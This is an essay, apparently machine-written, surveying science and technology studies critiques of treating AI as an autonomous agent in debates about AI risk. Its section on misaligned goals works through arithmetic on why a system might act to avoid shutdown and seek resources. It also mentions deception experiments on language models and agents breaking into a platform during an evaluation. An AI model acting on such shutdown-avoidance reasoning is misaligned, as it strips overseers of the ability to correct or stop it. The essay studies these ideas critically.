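# Science and technology studies critiques of treating AI as an autonomous agent in debates about risk

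## What science and technology studies is, and the picture of AI risk it disputes

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make, use and give authority to scientific knowledge and technologies. It draws on sociology, history, anthropology and philosophy, and much of its work is close study of single cases, such as one laboratory or the history of one machine.

Many STS scholars who write about artificial intelligence object to the agentic framing, which describes AI risk as the danger that an AI system pursues goals of its own against human wishes. They prefer to study AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning the machines together with the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure that make them work. The two views could both be right, but they lead to different policies. People who think the danger lies in what a trained system is disposed to do will want research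 on training and control, and perhaps limits on which systems companies may build. Those who think it lies in the companies, their customers and their suppliers will look first to competition law, labour rights and public oversight.

### From scientific facts to bicycles

The field took its present shape in the 1970s. Sociologists had studied science before then, but mostly as an institution with norms, career patterns and rewards, and they left its content to scientists. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) describes the major change of the preceding decade, when sociologists began to study the theories and experiments themselves. The sociologist David Bloor provided their guiding rule, the symmetry principle, under which true and false beliefs call for the same kinds of explanation. Researchers observed work in laboratories or followed scientific controversies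 to see how they ended.

Pinch and Bijker wanted to study machines in the same way, which meant rejecting technological determinism. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner describes the naive form of determinism as the belief that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. The opposite view, which he calls the social determination of technology, is that what matters is the social or economic system around the machine. Winner thinks this view is a needed corrective, but he doubts that it accounts for everything troubling about technology.

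The bicycle is the standard example. Pinch and Bijker argue that only hindsight makes its history look the way determinists tell it, as a series of steps toward the modern machine, apart from a few comic failures. Lawson's Bicyclette, an important step in that account, failed commercially, while some of the supposed dead ends went into commercial production.

Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" to mean that different social groups attach different meanings to the same artefact, and that these meanings send its design in different directions. In the 1880s, for example, people disagreed about what the high-wheeled "Ordinary" bicycle, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, was. Its riders were young men with money and nerve who wanted a fast sporting machine. A larger wheel covers more ground for each turn of the pedals, so makers enlarged the front wheel, and as late as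 1892 the Rudge Ordinary had a 56-inch one. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebar when it hit a stone. Designers who took up that problem lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back, which led to a different line of bicycles.

The air tyre provoked a similar quarrel. Its promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, but some engineers thought it ugly and likely to make the bicycle slip sideways. One reviewer of a cycle exhibition predicted that its looks alone would keep it out of general use. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes on the case, the tyre won over sporting cyclists, who had never cared about vibration, because it was faster. The dispute ended when the tyre became a solution to the problem of speed instead of vibration. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the invention of the "safety bicycle" as a process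 that ran from 1879 to 1898, and reject the usual date of 1884.

Klein and Kleinman make the general claim in *The Social Construction of Technology* that technical requirements leave room for several designs, so a different design could have won. This is a reason to distrust anyone who talks about ever more capable AI systems as simply arriving, as if no one were deciding to fund and build them.

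The bicycle case supports only the limited claim that social construction explains how a technology came to have its properties. Those properties can still be real and dangerous. Social groups settled which bicycles got built and what counted as a good one, but when the wheel hit a brick, the rider went over the handlebar whatever anyone thought the machine was for.

### Coal mines and the sociotechnical system

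The phrase "sociotechnical system" comes from the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, gives a participant's account of its origin. In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity was not keeping pace, and absenteeism averaged 20%. The prevailing "longwall" method broke the work into single tasks, assigned one man to each, and left coordination to supervisors. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found the men on a new seam working in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. These groups had high output and low absenteeism.

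Until then, Trist writes, engineers had designed whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and everybody concerned accepted this. The best evidence against this approach came later, from Durham, where researchers compared two longwall faces with similar conditions, equipment and personnel but different ways of organising the work. The face with self-managing groups of 40 to 50 men produced 25% more coal at lower cost, and accidents, sickness and absence fell by half. This is one comparison, and Trist was not a neutral witness, but the equipment cannot explain the difference because it was the same on both faces. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it had other priorities and declined to encourage the method.

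Trist and his colleagues concluded that a workplace is both a social system and a technical system, and that its performance depends on how well the two fit. STS scholars now use the term "sociotechnical system" far more widely, for things as large as a power grid or the whole business of building and selling AI. The wider use can obscure what was plain in the mines, that the technical system mattered as much as the social one and had its own requirements. In the term's original sense, studying only the companies around an AI model leaves out as much as studying only the model.

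### Losing control without a machine that wants anything

Worry about runaway technology is much older than AI, and most of it has not depended on machines having wills. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) surveyed about two centuries of it, from Thomas Carlyle to Kurt Vonnegut. He used "autonomous technology" for every version of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. He admits that the idea is bizarre on its face, but he wanted to know why so many intelligent people had held it.

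Fiction often expresses this idea through a machine that comes alive and rebels. Winner reads the machine's life as a symbol of human life that people have transferred to it. They hand over their capacity to work, move and think, and then encounter it as something foreign. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" describes a catastrophe that doesn't require a malicious machine. People live underground, depend on a vast apparatus for everything, and can no longer imagine living otherwise.

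Part of Winner's explanation is what he calls technological drift, in which many technologies, each adopted for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. People still decide whether to use a particular device, but nobody chooses the combined result. Democratic politics copes badly with drift, because interest groups form around harms that their members can see, and by the time those harms are visible the change has often taken hold. Winner also argues that "unintended consequences" are in a sense part of the plan. Societies adopt new technology expecting it to do more than anyone planned, since the surprises are often profitable, but they seldom plan to prevent the bad ones.

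He also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His example is the standardised school test. A machine-scored, multiple-choice exam cannot measure writing, so teachers stop requiring writing and pupils get worse at it, though no one decided that writing was unimportant. Large technical systems depend on so many outside conditions that the organisations running them go further and try to control those conditions. Winner's account of how this happens is abstract, and he leans heavily on the French theorist Jacques Ellul, who tended to overstate things. But the account does establish that human control can fail without a hostile machine, so rejecting the idea of a hostile machine does not rule out a loss of control.

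### The argument from misaligned goals

The agentic argument starts from something close to Winner's school test. Developers train a modern AI system to achieve outcomes rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They score what it does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score stands in for what they want, but a system can score well without doing what they want. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, quotes one paper's list of the technical problems: reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and uninterpretability. Reward misspecification means that the score leaves out something that matters. Goal misgeneralisation means that the system learns a disposition that earned high scores in training but leads to different outcomes in new situations. Uninterpretability means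 that developers cannot read the system's internal workings well enough to find out whether this has happened. The result may be misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system is disposed to bring about and what its developers or users intend.

Greater ability would not by itself close the gap. Defenders of the argument hold that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a hostile history of these ideas, calls this the orthogonality thesis and pairs it with "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any final goal gives a system reason to seek power and resources.

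Arithmetic shows why the second claim is plausible. Suppose a system ranks plans by their expected results. Finishing its task is worth *q*, but with probability *s* someone switches it off first and it achieves nothing. Its expected result is (1 − *s*)*q*. A plan that lowers the probability of shutdown to *t* adds (*s* − *t*)*q*, so the system ranks that plan higher whenever this gain exceeds any loss the plan causes. This holds whether *q* counts paperclips, profits or cured patients. Much the same reasoning applies to gaining money, computing power and access to other machines, because they raise the chance of success at nearly any task.

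The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion than some people draw from it. A system will not behave like this if it looks only one step ahead, or if its training has made it rank resisting shutdown very low. A system too weak to resist poses little danger whether or not it would try. The argument applies only if training produces capable systems that select actions for their long-run results, and we need experiments to find out how often it does.

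Very little of this requires a mind in the everyday sense. The system need not be conscious, fear death, resent its makers or have free will. It does need something that works as a model of consequences, including the consequences of being off, and it must use that model to choose actions. Its dispositions must also be stable enough across situations that attributing an aim to it helps predict what it will do. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has goals in the full sense, but the calculation about shutdown is the same either way.

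Many published versions of the argument do, however, rely on machines having minds. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers they reviewed tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. In one, machines acquire motives when they become aware of their own mortality. Critics of such claims are responding to something people have written, but it is the weaker version of the argument.

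### Incomplete, harmful or mistaken

Critics of the agentic framing claim that it is incomplete, politically harmful, and conceptually mistaken. They often don't distinguish these claims, though any one of them could be true and the other two false.

Critics who call the framing incomplete mean that it leaves out causes. *Autonomous systems and their attachments* (2023), a call for a conference panel from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), proposes studying AI's "attachments" instead of its autonomy, including who pays for the infrastructure and how the world might have to change to accommodate robots. Bareis and colleagues come closest to measuring what is left out. They searched the 81 papers they examined for the material, institutional and economic conditions that an out-of-control AI would need, such as investment, chips and server farms, and found that almost none of the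 papers mentioned any. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad on the physical and resource limits to growth in AI capabilities.

The gap is real, but the sample somewhat exaggerates it. The reviewers included only papers found in two academic indexes in September 2024, and they note that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate. They also accuse the literature of technological determinism because it treats rising capability as a given. That may be a fair criticism of its forecasting, but it does not refute the argument from misaligned goals, which someone can accept while believing that governments could halt AI development tomorrow. If the framing is merely incomplete, the danger it describes remains, with more causes to study and more places to intervene.

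The claim of political harm is about how talk of rogue AI affects public debate. O'Sullivan argues that it draws attention away from people whom algorithms already harm, such as warehouse workers under automated surveillance, and lets the companies that build AI pose as humanity's guardians. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest requirements on the developers of very large models. Versions of this complaint predate the AI debate. Winner quotes Seymour Melman's objection that people can be captives only of other people, and that picturing them as controlled by a weapons system makes them feel helpless. He also recalls that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes.

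O'Sullivan shows that regulators gave weight to future systems, but not that present harms would otherwise have received more attention, and he acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates both. Even if he is right about the politics, a warning can serve the interests of the people who give it and still be correct.

The claim of conceptual mistake is much more ambitious than the other two. It holds that an AI system is the wrong kind of thing to have goals of its own, so the feared event is misdescribed. Bareis and colleagues come close to this claim when they object that no one has explained how consciousness would emerge from more algorithmic performance. This is a good objection to the papers that rely on machine consciousness. To answer the version of the risk argument that needs only stable, outcome-directed dispositions, a critic would have to show that trained systems cannot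 have such dispositions, or that every apparent case is really shorthand for choices that people made. Showing either would rule out the danger as the agentic framing describes it, which neither of the other claims could do.

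## How many techniques come to be discussed as one acting thing

Critics who argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing to have goals often start from a simpler complaint, that AI is not one thing. In their view, people already make a mistake when they group many different techniques under one name, before they go on to predict that AI will take jobs, will cure cancer or might kill everyone.

### One name for unrelated systems

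In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) traces the term to a funding proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They needed a label for work as varied as programming languages and artificial neurons, and they wanted some distance from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender therefore regards it as a marketing term from the start. Today it covers programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender argues that these programs are separate and purpose-built, but the shared name makes them look like a single machine that can learn anything.

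Bender is right about the protein program and the face matcher but wrong about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A single language model can translate, write software, summarise a contract and solve mathematical problems using the same stored numbers, and nobody built it for any one of those jobs. Bender suspects that people read reasoning into what is only the repeated output of likely next words. Even if she is right about how the model works, it can still do the same range of tasks.

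Her complaint about muddled debate is harder to answer. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* retells a thought experiment by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People would argue about safety or cost without getting anywhere, because some would be thinking of bicycles and others of spacecraft. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which sorts the systems called "military AI", proposes avoiding the term as far as possible and naming the exact system being discussed.

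The argument from misaligned goals would still hold under this rule, and would probably improve. It applies to systems that choose actions for their long-run results, not to face matchers, and someone who had to name those systems would find it harder to switch from a chatbot to a superintelligence partway through a paragraph.

### Suchman on why the lumping goes unnoticed

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, is more interested in how it came to seem so natural to treat AI as a single thing. *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (Suchman, 2023) starts from the oddity that people argue about almost everything to do with AI, yet hardly anyone argues about whether there is such a thing.

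Suchman reads "AI" as a label for the currently dominant ways of extracting statistical correlations from large data sets. In an earlier essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, she called it a "cover term". She explains how a label comes to be treated as a thing with a phrase from the philosopher of science Helen Verran, the "hardening of the categories". Roughly, people make a grouping for some purpose and later treat it as a division they found in the world. Suchman thinks this happens twice with AI, because the techniques also depend on fixed categories.

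*AI and National Security*, her interview with Hendrix (2021), gives an example of the second kind. Programs that tell dogs from cats use categories that nearly everyone agrees on, but people dispute who counts as a "combatant" or a "terrorist", and a program trained on labelled examples inherits whatever the labellers decided. In 2017 the US Department of Defense announced Project Maven, which began by labelling objects in drone video. Suchman objects that hitting targets more precisely does not settle who should have been a target. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for air strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, which killed 3,341 people. Only 52 of them were known high-value targets, and 2,565 are listed only as "other". These strikes all came before Maven, so the figures are evidence about the categories, not about how well Maven's software works.

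Suchman also argues that vagueness helps sustain the label "AI". She told Hendrix about a press conference at which General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, struggled to say what AI was. He resorted to citing Netflix and Amazon recommendations as examples, while maintaining that AI would be everywhere in his department. Suchman believes that many officials don't understand the technology and assume that somebody else does. In a passage of the 2023 article that Downes quotes on his website, she calls this a "strategic vagueness" that serves AI's promoters.

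Once people are used to talking about AI as one thing, it attracts investment, which pays for more techniques under the same name. Failures do not necessarily interrupt this cycle. Suchman says that a US commission on AI and national security, whose members came largely from technology companies and defence agencies, treated the technology's limits as reasons to spend more on it.

Finally, Suchman argues that critics help sustain the idea of AI as a single acting thing when they leave it unquestioned. People who argue about whether AI will destroy jobs or humanity assume that there is an AI that does things, so each new controversy reinforces that belief. Suchman doesn't deny that the techniques are real and spreading, but she wants people to examine where particular ones are used, on whom, and with what effects.

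In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) examine the anti-AI protests of 2026. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, as if these were all one enemy. Luccioni and LaCroix identify three problems with the word "AI". It has no fixed class of objects to refer to, people share no test for what qualifies as AI, and the things it covers may have no common nature. They conclude that protest against "AI" strengthens the companies that sell it, because saying that AI might end civilisation makes their products seem powerful.

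Some of Luccioni and LaCroix's own evidence counts against their claim that protests against "AI" in general backfire. They report that New York State, Thailand and several cities have temporarily halted the building of data centres, partly because of public opposition. That opposition held up something specific that the companies need, even though its slogans were vague. Luccioni and LaCroix don't compare protests against "AI" with protests that name a particular system, so their claim remains a conjecture. Their further claim, that policies to govern AI must fail because the word has no unified referent, is too strong. Traffic law can use the word "vehicle" because it defines the word and then sets different rules for lorries and bicycles.

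### Two meanings of autonomy

When people discuss many AI techniques as a single thing, calling that thing autonomous makes it an actor. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio blame much of the public fear of AI on confusion over the word "autonomous".

They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company it can find. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user to choose, and another breaks the tie itself, alphabetically or at random. The second version is more autonomous, but not only because it runs without help. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help either, yet nobody would call it autonomous, because its programmer settled every step in advance. The trading program's course depends on what it encounters while running. In this technical sense, an artefact is autonomous when its course of action takes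 shape at run time, in response to its surroundings, without a person stepping in.

In ordinary speech, autonomy means a person's freedom to choose and to have interests of their own. Johnson and Verdicchio think that when the public hears about autonomous machines, it imagines this human autonomy rather than the technical kind the machines have, and that some researchers do the same.

They also accuse AI researchers of "sociotechnical blindness", meaning that the researchers forget all the people whose decisions make an AI system possible. They propose using "computational artefact" for the program or robot, and "AI system" for the whole sociotechnical system it belongs to. They test the idea on an example by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills whoever tries to unplug it. They reply that somebody would have to give this robot sensors that detect people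 and an arm or a gun to harm them with, and that its software would have to contain the instruction to pull the trigger. They add that the owner of a Roomba can be sure it won't climb the walls, even without knowing where it will go next.

This works well for a Roomba but less well for software whose built-in actions are very general. Johnson and Verdicchio mention a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users, and they are reassured that it did not also learn to use internet banking. Developers now connect language models to web browsers and command lines, through which a model can attempt most of what a person can do at a computer. Johnson and Verdicchio would rightly insist that people decided to connect them, but that decision does not settle or reveal what the model will do next. Johnson and Verdicchio also accept that the instruction to pull the trigger could enter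 the robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning". This is a large concession, because the argument from misaligned goals is about dispositions that training produces and nobody wrote down.

That argument relies only on the technical sense of autonomy, so separating the two meanings addresses only the fear that machines will acquire free will.

### What the review of 81 papers can show

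Johnson and Verdicchio's article is one of a handful of sceptical papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues, who examined what academic writing on AI and existential risk takes for granted. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly indexes Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI alongside phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that used terms such as "rogue AI". The search returned 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, then excluded 78 papers after reading the abstracts and another 29 on closer reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, what it said about the timing and probability of disaster, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

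Besides papers that leave out chips and investors or appeal to machine consciousness, they found many that treat AI as humanity's competitor. These papers measure AI's progress by games and benchmark tests, and some then infer general ability from success at narrow tasks. Papers also tend to switch partway through from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually without clearly defining it, at about the point where they bring in mental states. This is good evidence for Suchman's complaint, because one name covers both existing software and something hypothetical.

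Dates and probabilities are also very common in these papers. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues suggest that such numbers make the writers look like experts on the future. They may well have that effect, but a number and a date also let readers check a forecast against events, which they can't do if it only says "soon".

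The review reports results in phrases such as "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether a habit appears in 20 of the papers or 60. However, the reviewers have published the list of papers, so readers can count for themselves.

The choice of papers is a bigger problem. Much technical research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, appears in arXiv preprints, company reports or online forums, which these indexes don't cover. The reviewers also kept only papers whose main subject was existential risk, so they would probably have excluded a laboratory experiment on whether training makes a model deceptive, even if it had appeared in an indexed journal. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the indexes miss some views, but the ones they mention are those of critics of the existential-risk literature. The search also took place 22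 months before OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

The review concludes that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the review leaves out most of the experiments and so can't show that the evidence is thin.

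### Pictures of the future and the rules they suggest

STS scholars call shared pictures of this kind sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff, who developed the idea, defines them as visions of a desirable future that a group shares and performs in public, that institutions stabilize, and that people expect science and technology to help bring about. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use the concept to compare three camps in the AI debate, taking one text from each.

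The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, envisions a superintelligence that pursues its own objectives and pushes humanity aside. It wants an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees AI as an engine of growth that can solve any material problem, so he considers regulation the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms, sees many technologies in particular places, each serving somebody's interests. Its research rules are that communities should help frame the questions, participants should be paid, and anyone may refuse to build a harmful system. MIRI and Andreessen each treat AI as a single thing and favour a single broad policy towards it. An off switch would make little sense as a response to DAIR's concerns, which are about many separate technologies.

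Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three camps, including DAIR, are determinists, because each says that the future is fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. They deserve credit for applying their method to the critics too. But "this will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is trying to get the patient treated, and is not a fatalist.

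They see similar assumptions in laws. President Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶ computing operations as a trigger for regulation, which assumes that a model's danger grows with the computation behind it. But they admit that they have not shown how any camp's picture reached the officials who wrote such rules. With only one text per camp, the comparison can show that different pictures fit different rules, but not that the pictures produced the rules.

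They would prefer governments to collect evidence of what AI systems actually do, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They cite nuclear regulators, who tightened safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge that, on MIRI's account, nobody could revise anything after a serious loss of control, but they don't resolve this difficulty. Their approach depends heavily on whether smaller failures come first and whether people recognise them as warnings.

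### A trained model is a thing

The objections to lumping techniques together apply to "AI" as a category, but not to a particular trained model. A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, stored in files with a version name. Anyone with the files can copy them, run the model on other machines and measure what it does, and other people can repeat the measurement. Studying a particular version of a model is therefore consistent with Suchman's call for attention to specific techniques.

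When developers publish a model's weights, many organisations with different staff and purposes run identical files, which makes it possible to check whether a tendency belongs to the model or to its surroundings. If the model flatters users in nearly all of these settings, the differences between the organisations can't explain the flattery. The developer's training choices may explain how the tendency arose, but it is now part of the files. The Durham coal-face comparison also held the technology constant while the organisation varied, and there the results differed, which pointed to the organisation. Likewise, if the flattery turned up in only one company's product, the first place to look would be whatever that company had added.

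Bareis and colleagues quote a complaint by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that benchmark tests mostly treat what they measure as a property of individual models. But a score may depend on the wording of the instructions or the tools the testers supplied, so a single result supports a claim about the model only if it holds up when those change.

It also matters which object people mean. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) recounts why philosophers long doubted that there are clear conditions for when a human-made object remains the same thing over time. The usual example is the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank. A model's weights are easier to identify than a ship, since two sets are the same if every number matches. Commercial products are harder to identify because a company can keep a chatbot's name while it replaces the model underneath, rewrites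 the standing instructions and adds new tools. A safety test from March may therefore not apply to what customers are using in June.

An operator can also run a thousand copies of the same weights at once, give each copy a different task and let the copies exchange messages. It is unclear whether to count these as one actor, a thousand, or none. The weights are a single object with a version number, but that doesn't settle the question, because a spreadsheet program is too, and people don't usually call it an actor.

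## Whether agency belongs to the machine or is ascribed to it

Many people now call a chatbot that can use a web browser an "agent", though they rarely call a spreadsheet an actor. Some sociologists and anthropologists think that agency consists in this difference in treatment. They see agency as ascribed, meaning that it is a status people give to an entity and not a property inside it. On this relational view, being an agent means that other people treat you as one and hold you to account for what you do. "Account" has a broad sense here, as when Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, describes designers as trying to make a machine's behaviour "accountably rational", meaning reasonable or intelligible to others.

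If there is no other kind of agency, the agentic framing starts from a mistake, because training could never put agency into a model.

### Six definitions of an agent

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, turn this view into a criticism of AI research. To find out what AI researchers since the mid-1990s had meant by "agent", they searched Google Scholar for terms such as "language agent", read the most cited results, and followed citations back to earlier definitions and forward to papers that had taken them up. From these they picked a few definitions they considered exemplary.

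They compared six definitions from 1993 to 1997 on a grid adapted from Enfield and Kockelman's work in linguistic anthropology. Half of the grid covers flexibility, meaning whether an agent controls its behaviour, can design that behaviour to accomplish something, and can foresee how others will react. The other half covers accountability, meaning whether others praise or blame the agent, whether it has a right to act, and whether it has duties. All six definitions include control and design. Only the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many interacting agents, includes foresight about others or any form of accountability. His agents may owe a favour to an agent that has helped them. The other five, including the one in Russell and Norvig's well-known textbook, describe an agent by what it can do.

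Timaite and Castelle conclude that the concept was incoherent "if we take relational accountability as fundamental to the concept of agency", and their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. The grid shows that these researchers left accountability out, but an omission doesn't make a definition incoherent. An engineer can ask whether a program copes with a changing environment without asking who is accountable for it. Six hand-picked definitions also can't show how common the omission was.

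AI researchers also knew that agency could be treated as something observers ascribe. Timaite and Castelle recount that Jeffrey Bradshaw's 1997 introduction to software agents contrasted this "ascriptive" approach with a "descriptive" one that lists an agent's properties. Bradshaw reported that many researchers found the list more acceptable.

### Whether AI systems can have "increasing agency"

Recent papers go further and treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. Timaite and Castelle call talk of increasing agency nonsensical. They cite a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on the harms of "increasingly agentic" systems, and an OpenAI white paper that uses the word "agenticness".

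Timaite and Castelle draw on linguistic anthropology. Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity, and that researchers should study how people in particular times and places talk about it. Some languages make this easy to observe. Speakers of Samoan, which Alessandro Duranti studied, can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", so their grammar gives clues about whom they see as an agent. English speakers can leave the agent out by using a passive verb. Timaite and Castelle infer that agency depends on who is judging and in what setting, so it can't be a function of a model's weights alone. They do agree that people are treating language models as agents more often.

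The Samoan evidence shows that people attribute agency and that their grammar can reveal these attributions, but it doesn't show that the attributions can't be right or wrong. A boy who throws a rock has done something that a falling boy has not, whatever language the onlookers speak. Anyone who dislikes the phrase "increasing agency" can also state the claim in terms researchers can measure, by saying that a new system finishes longer tasks with less help than the previous one.

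Timaite and Castelle have a better objection to some experiments on whether language models deceive people. Drawing on work by Summerfield and colleagues, they point out that some experimenters tell the model it has a goal that involves deception. In their view, these experimenters assume the agency they then discover, much like Azande witch-doctors, who used divination to find hidden intentions. When the instructions supply the goal, the experiment can't show that the model formed it. It can still show that the model will deceive people in pursuit of a goal, which is useful to know before giving it one. Experimenters can also remove the instruction and repeat the test.

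### Licensing a machine to act

Timaite and Castelle take their positive proposal from *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024), which defines agency as "a socially granted license to issue actions". People acquire this license in social practice, where others monitor how they use it. Anicker and colleagues sort agents by the abilities others attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. They want sociologists to study when people start treating AI systems as agents and to stop asking what agency really is.

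People who share a language and culture can still disagree about whether a machine is an agent. Timaite and Castelle report an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some participants came to see ChatGPT as an agent and others didn't. According to the Sentience Institute's summary of *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities on agency, meaning abilities such as planning and acting. On average, they placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants. These ratings are good evidence of how people regard AI but poor evidence of what it can do, since AI systems can write computer programs and ants can't.

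Timaite and Castelle want regulators to turn the informal licence into a legal one. Their example is California, which sets insurance rules for driverless cars and has both granted and revoked permission for them to operate. They oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because companies could use that status to avoid liability. They also suggest asking people who use AI agents questions such as whether they would blame the agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one back. These questions sounded absurd in 2025, which all but guaranteed that it would not be "the year of the AI agent".

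Businesses have put agents to work anyway, because a program can repair software without exchanging gifts. The licensing proposal is more persuasive, but it doesn't need the relational theory behind it. Only an authority can grant the status of licensed driver, but it first tests whether the applicant can drive.

### Weapons and a photocopier

The relational view owes much to Lucy Suchman, whose work on the "thingness" of AI raises a related worry. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Suchman and Weber (2016) apply this view to autonomous weapons. They treat autonomy as an effect of how people talk about humans and machines and join or separate them in practice, not as an intrinsic capacity of a weapon. In their opening, which Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line* reproduces, they present military automation as the result of practices that people can change, rather than an inevitable advance.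 They also start from the premise that killing in war is legal only where it is possible to tell combatants from non-combatants.

In April 2016 Suchman briefed a meeting of experts in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. Her briefing, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), defines autonomy as self-directed action and treats it as lawful only if the weapon can recognise legitimate targets. If a weapon and its operators can't tell civilians from combatants, civilians are in the same danger whether or not the weapon is called autonomous.

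Suchman's interest in how people make sense of machines goes back to her doctoral research on a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The research became the 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, which *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) calls a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of AI. An earlier report of the thesis, also titled *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), describes a large copier with an "expert help system" that displayed instructions step by step. Users answered questions about the job they wanted to do. The program then selected a plan for that job and treated whatever they did next as a step in it. It could detect only a few things, such as a closed cover or a selection on the screen.

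Suchman videotaped people using the machine for the first time, some in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they thought was going on. She transcribed the sessions in four columns: what users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, what it could detect, what it then displayed or did, and the designers' reason for that response.

One pair wanted five copies of a bound document. The designers' procedure called for making a single unbound copy first and using that to make the rest. When one copy came out, the pair thought something had gone wrong, but the display moved on to the next instruction because the program had no way to detect their confusion. Other users mistook a larger part of the copier for the "document cover" and closed it, which returned the machine to an earlier state. The display then repeated an instruction they had already followed, and some took it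 for a new one. After going through the steps again, one user decided the copier was "supposed to do it by itself".

The users supplied the understanding that the machine lacked. They read each display as a reply to what they had just done, and one credited the copier with noticing how the document lay on the glass. Suchman attributes this partly to the computer's complexity. Citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she observes that people describe the computer in terms of purposes because they can't follow its inner workings.

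The copier is a convincing case of people seeing more agency than there is, but Suchman didn't think purposeful action was only ascribed. She opens the thesis by contrasting European navigators, who follow a charted course, with those of the Pacific islands of Truk, who start with an objective and steer by the wind, waves and stars as conditions change. She argues that all human action is fundamentally like the Trukese kind. The copier's program had a plan but could not detect enough of its situation to depart from it sensibly. This finding is about one machine, but it suggests testing whether others still pursue the objective when circumstances upset the plan.

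### Reaching the same outcome by another route

Alignment researchers define goal-directedness in much the same way. They draw on an older literature, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) lists its criteria as equifinality, persistence, plasticity and concerted action. Roughly, a goal-directed system reaches the same end from different starting points, keeps going after a disturbance, changes its methods when necessary, and coordinates its parts. The practical test is to put an obstacle in its way and see whether it reaches the same outcome by a new route.

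*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a related test that psychologists use on rats. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal, rather than only a habit, which they infer if it keeps going there.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

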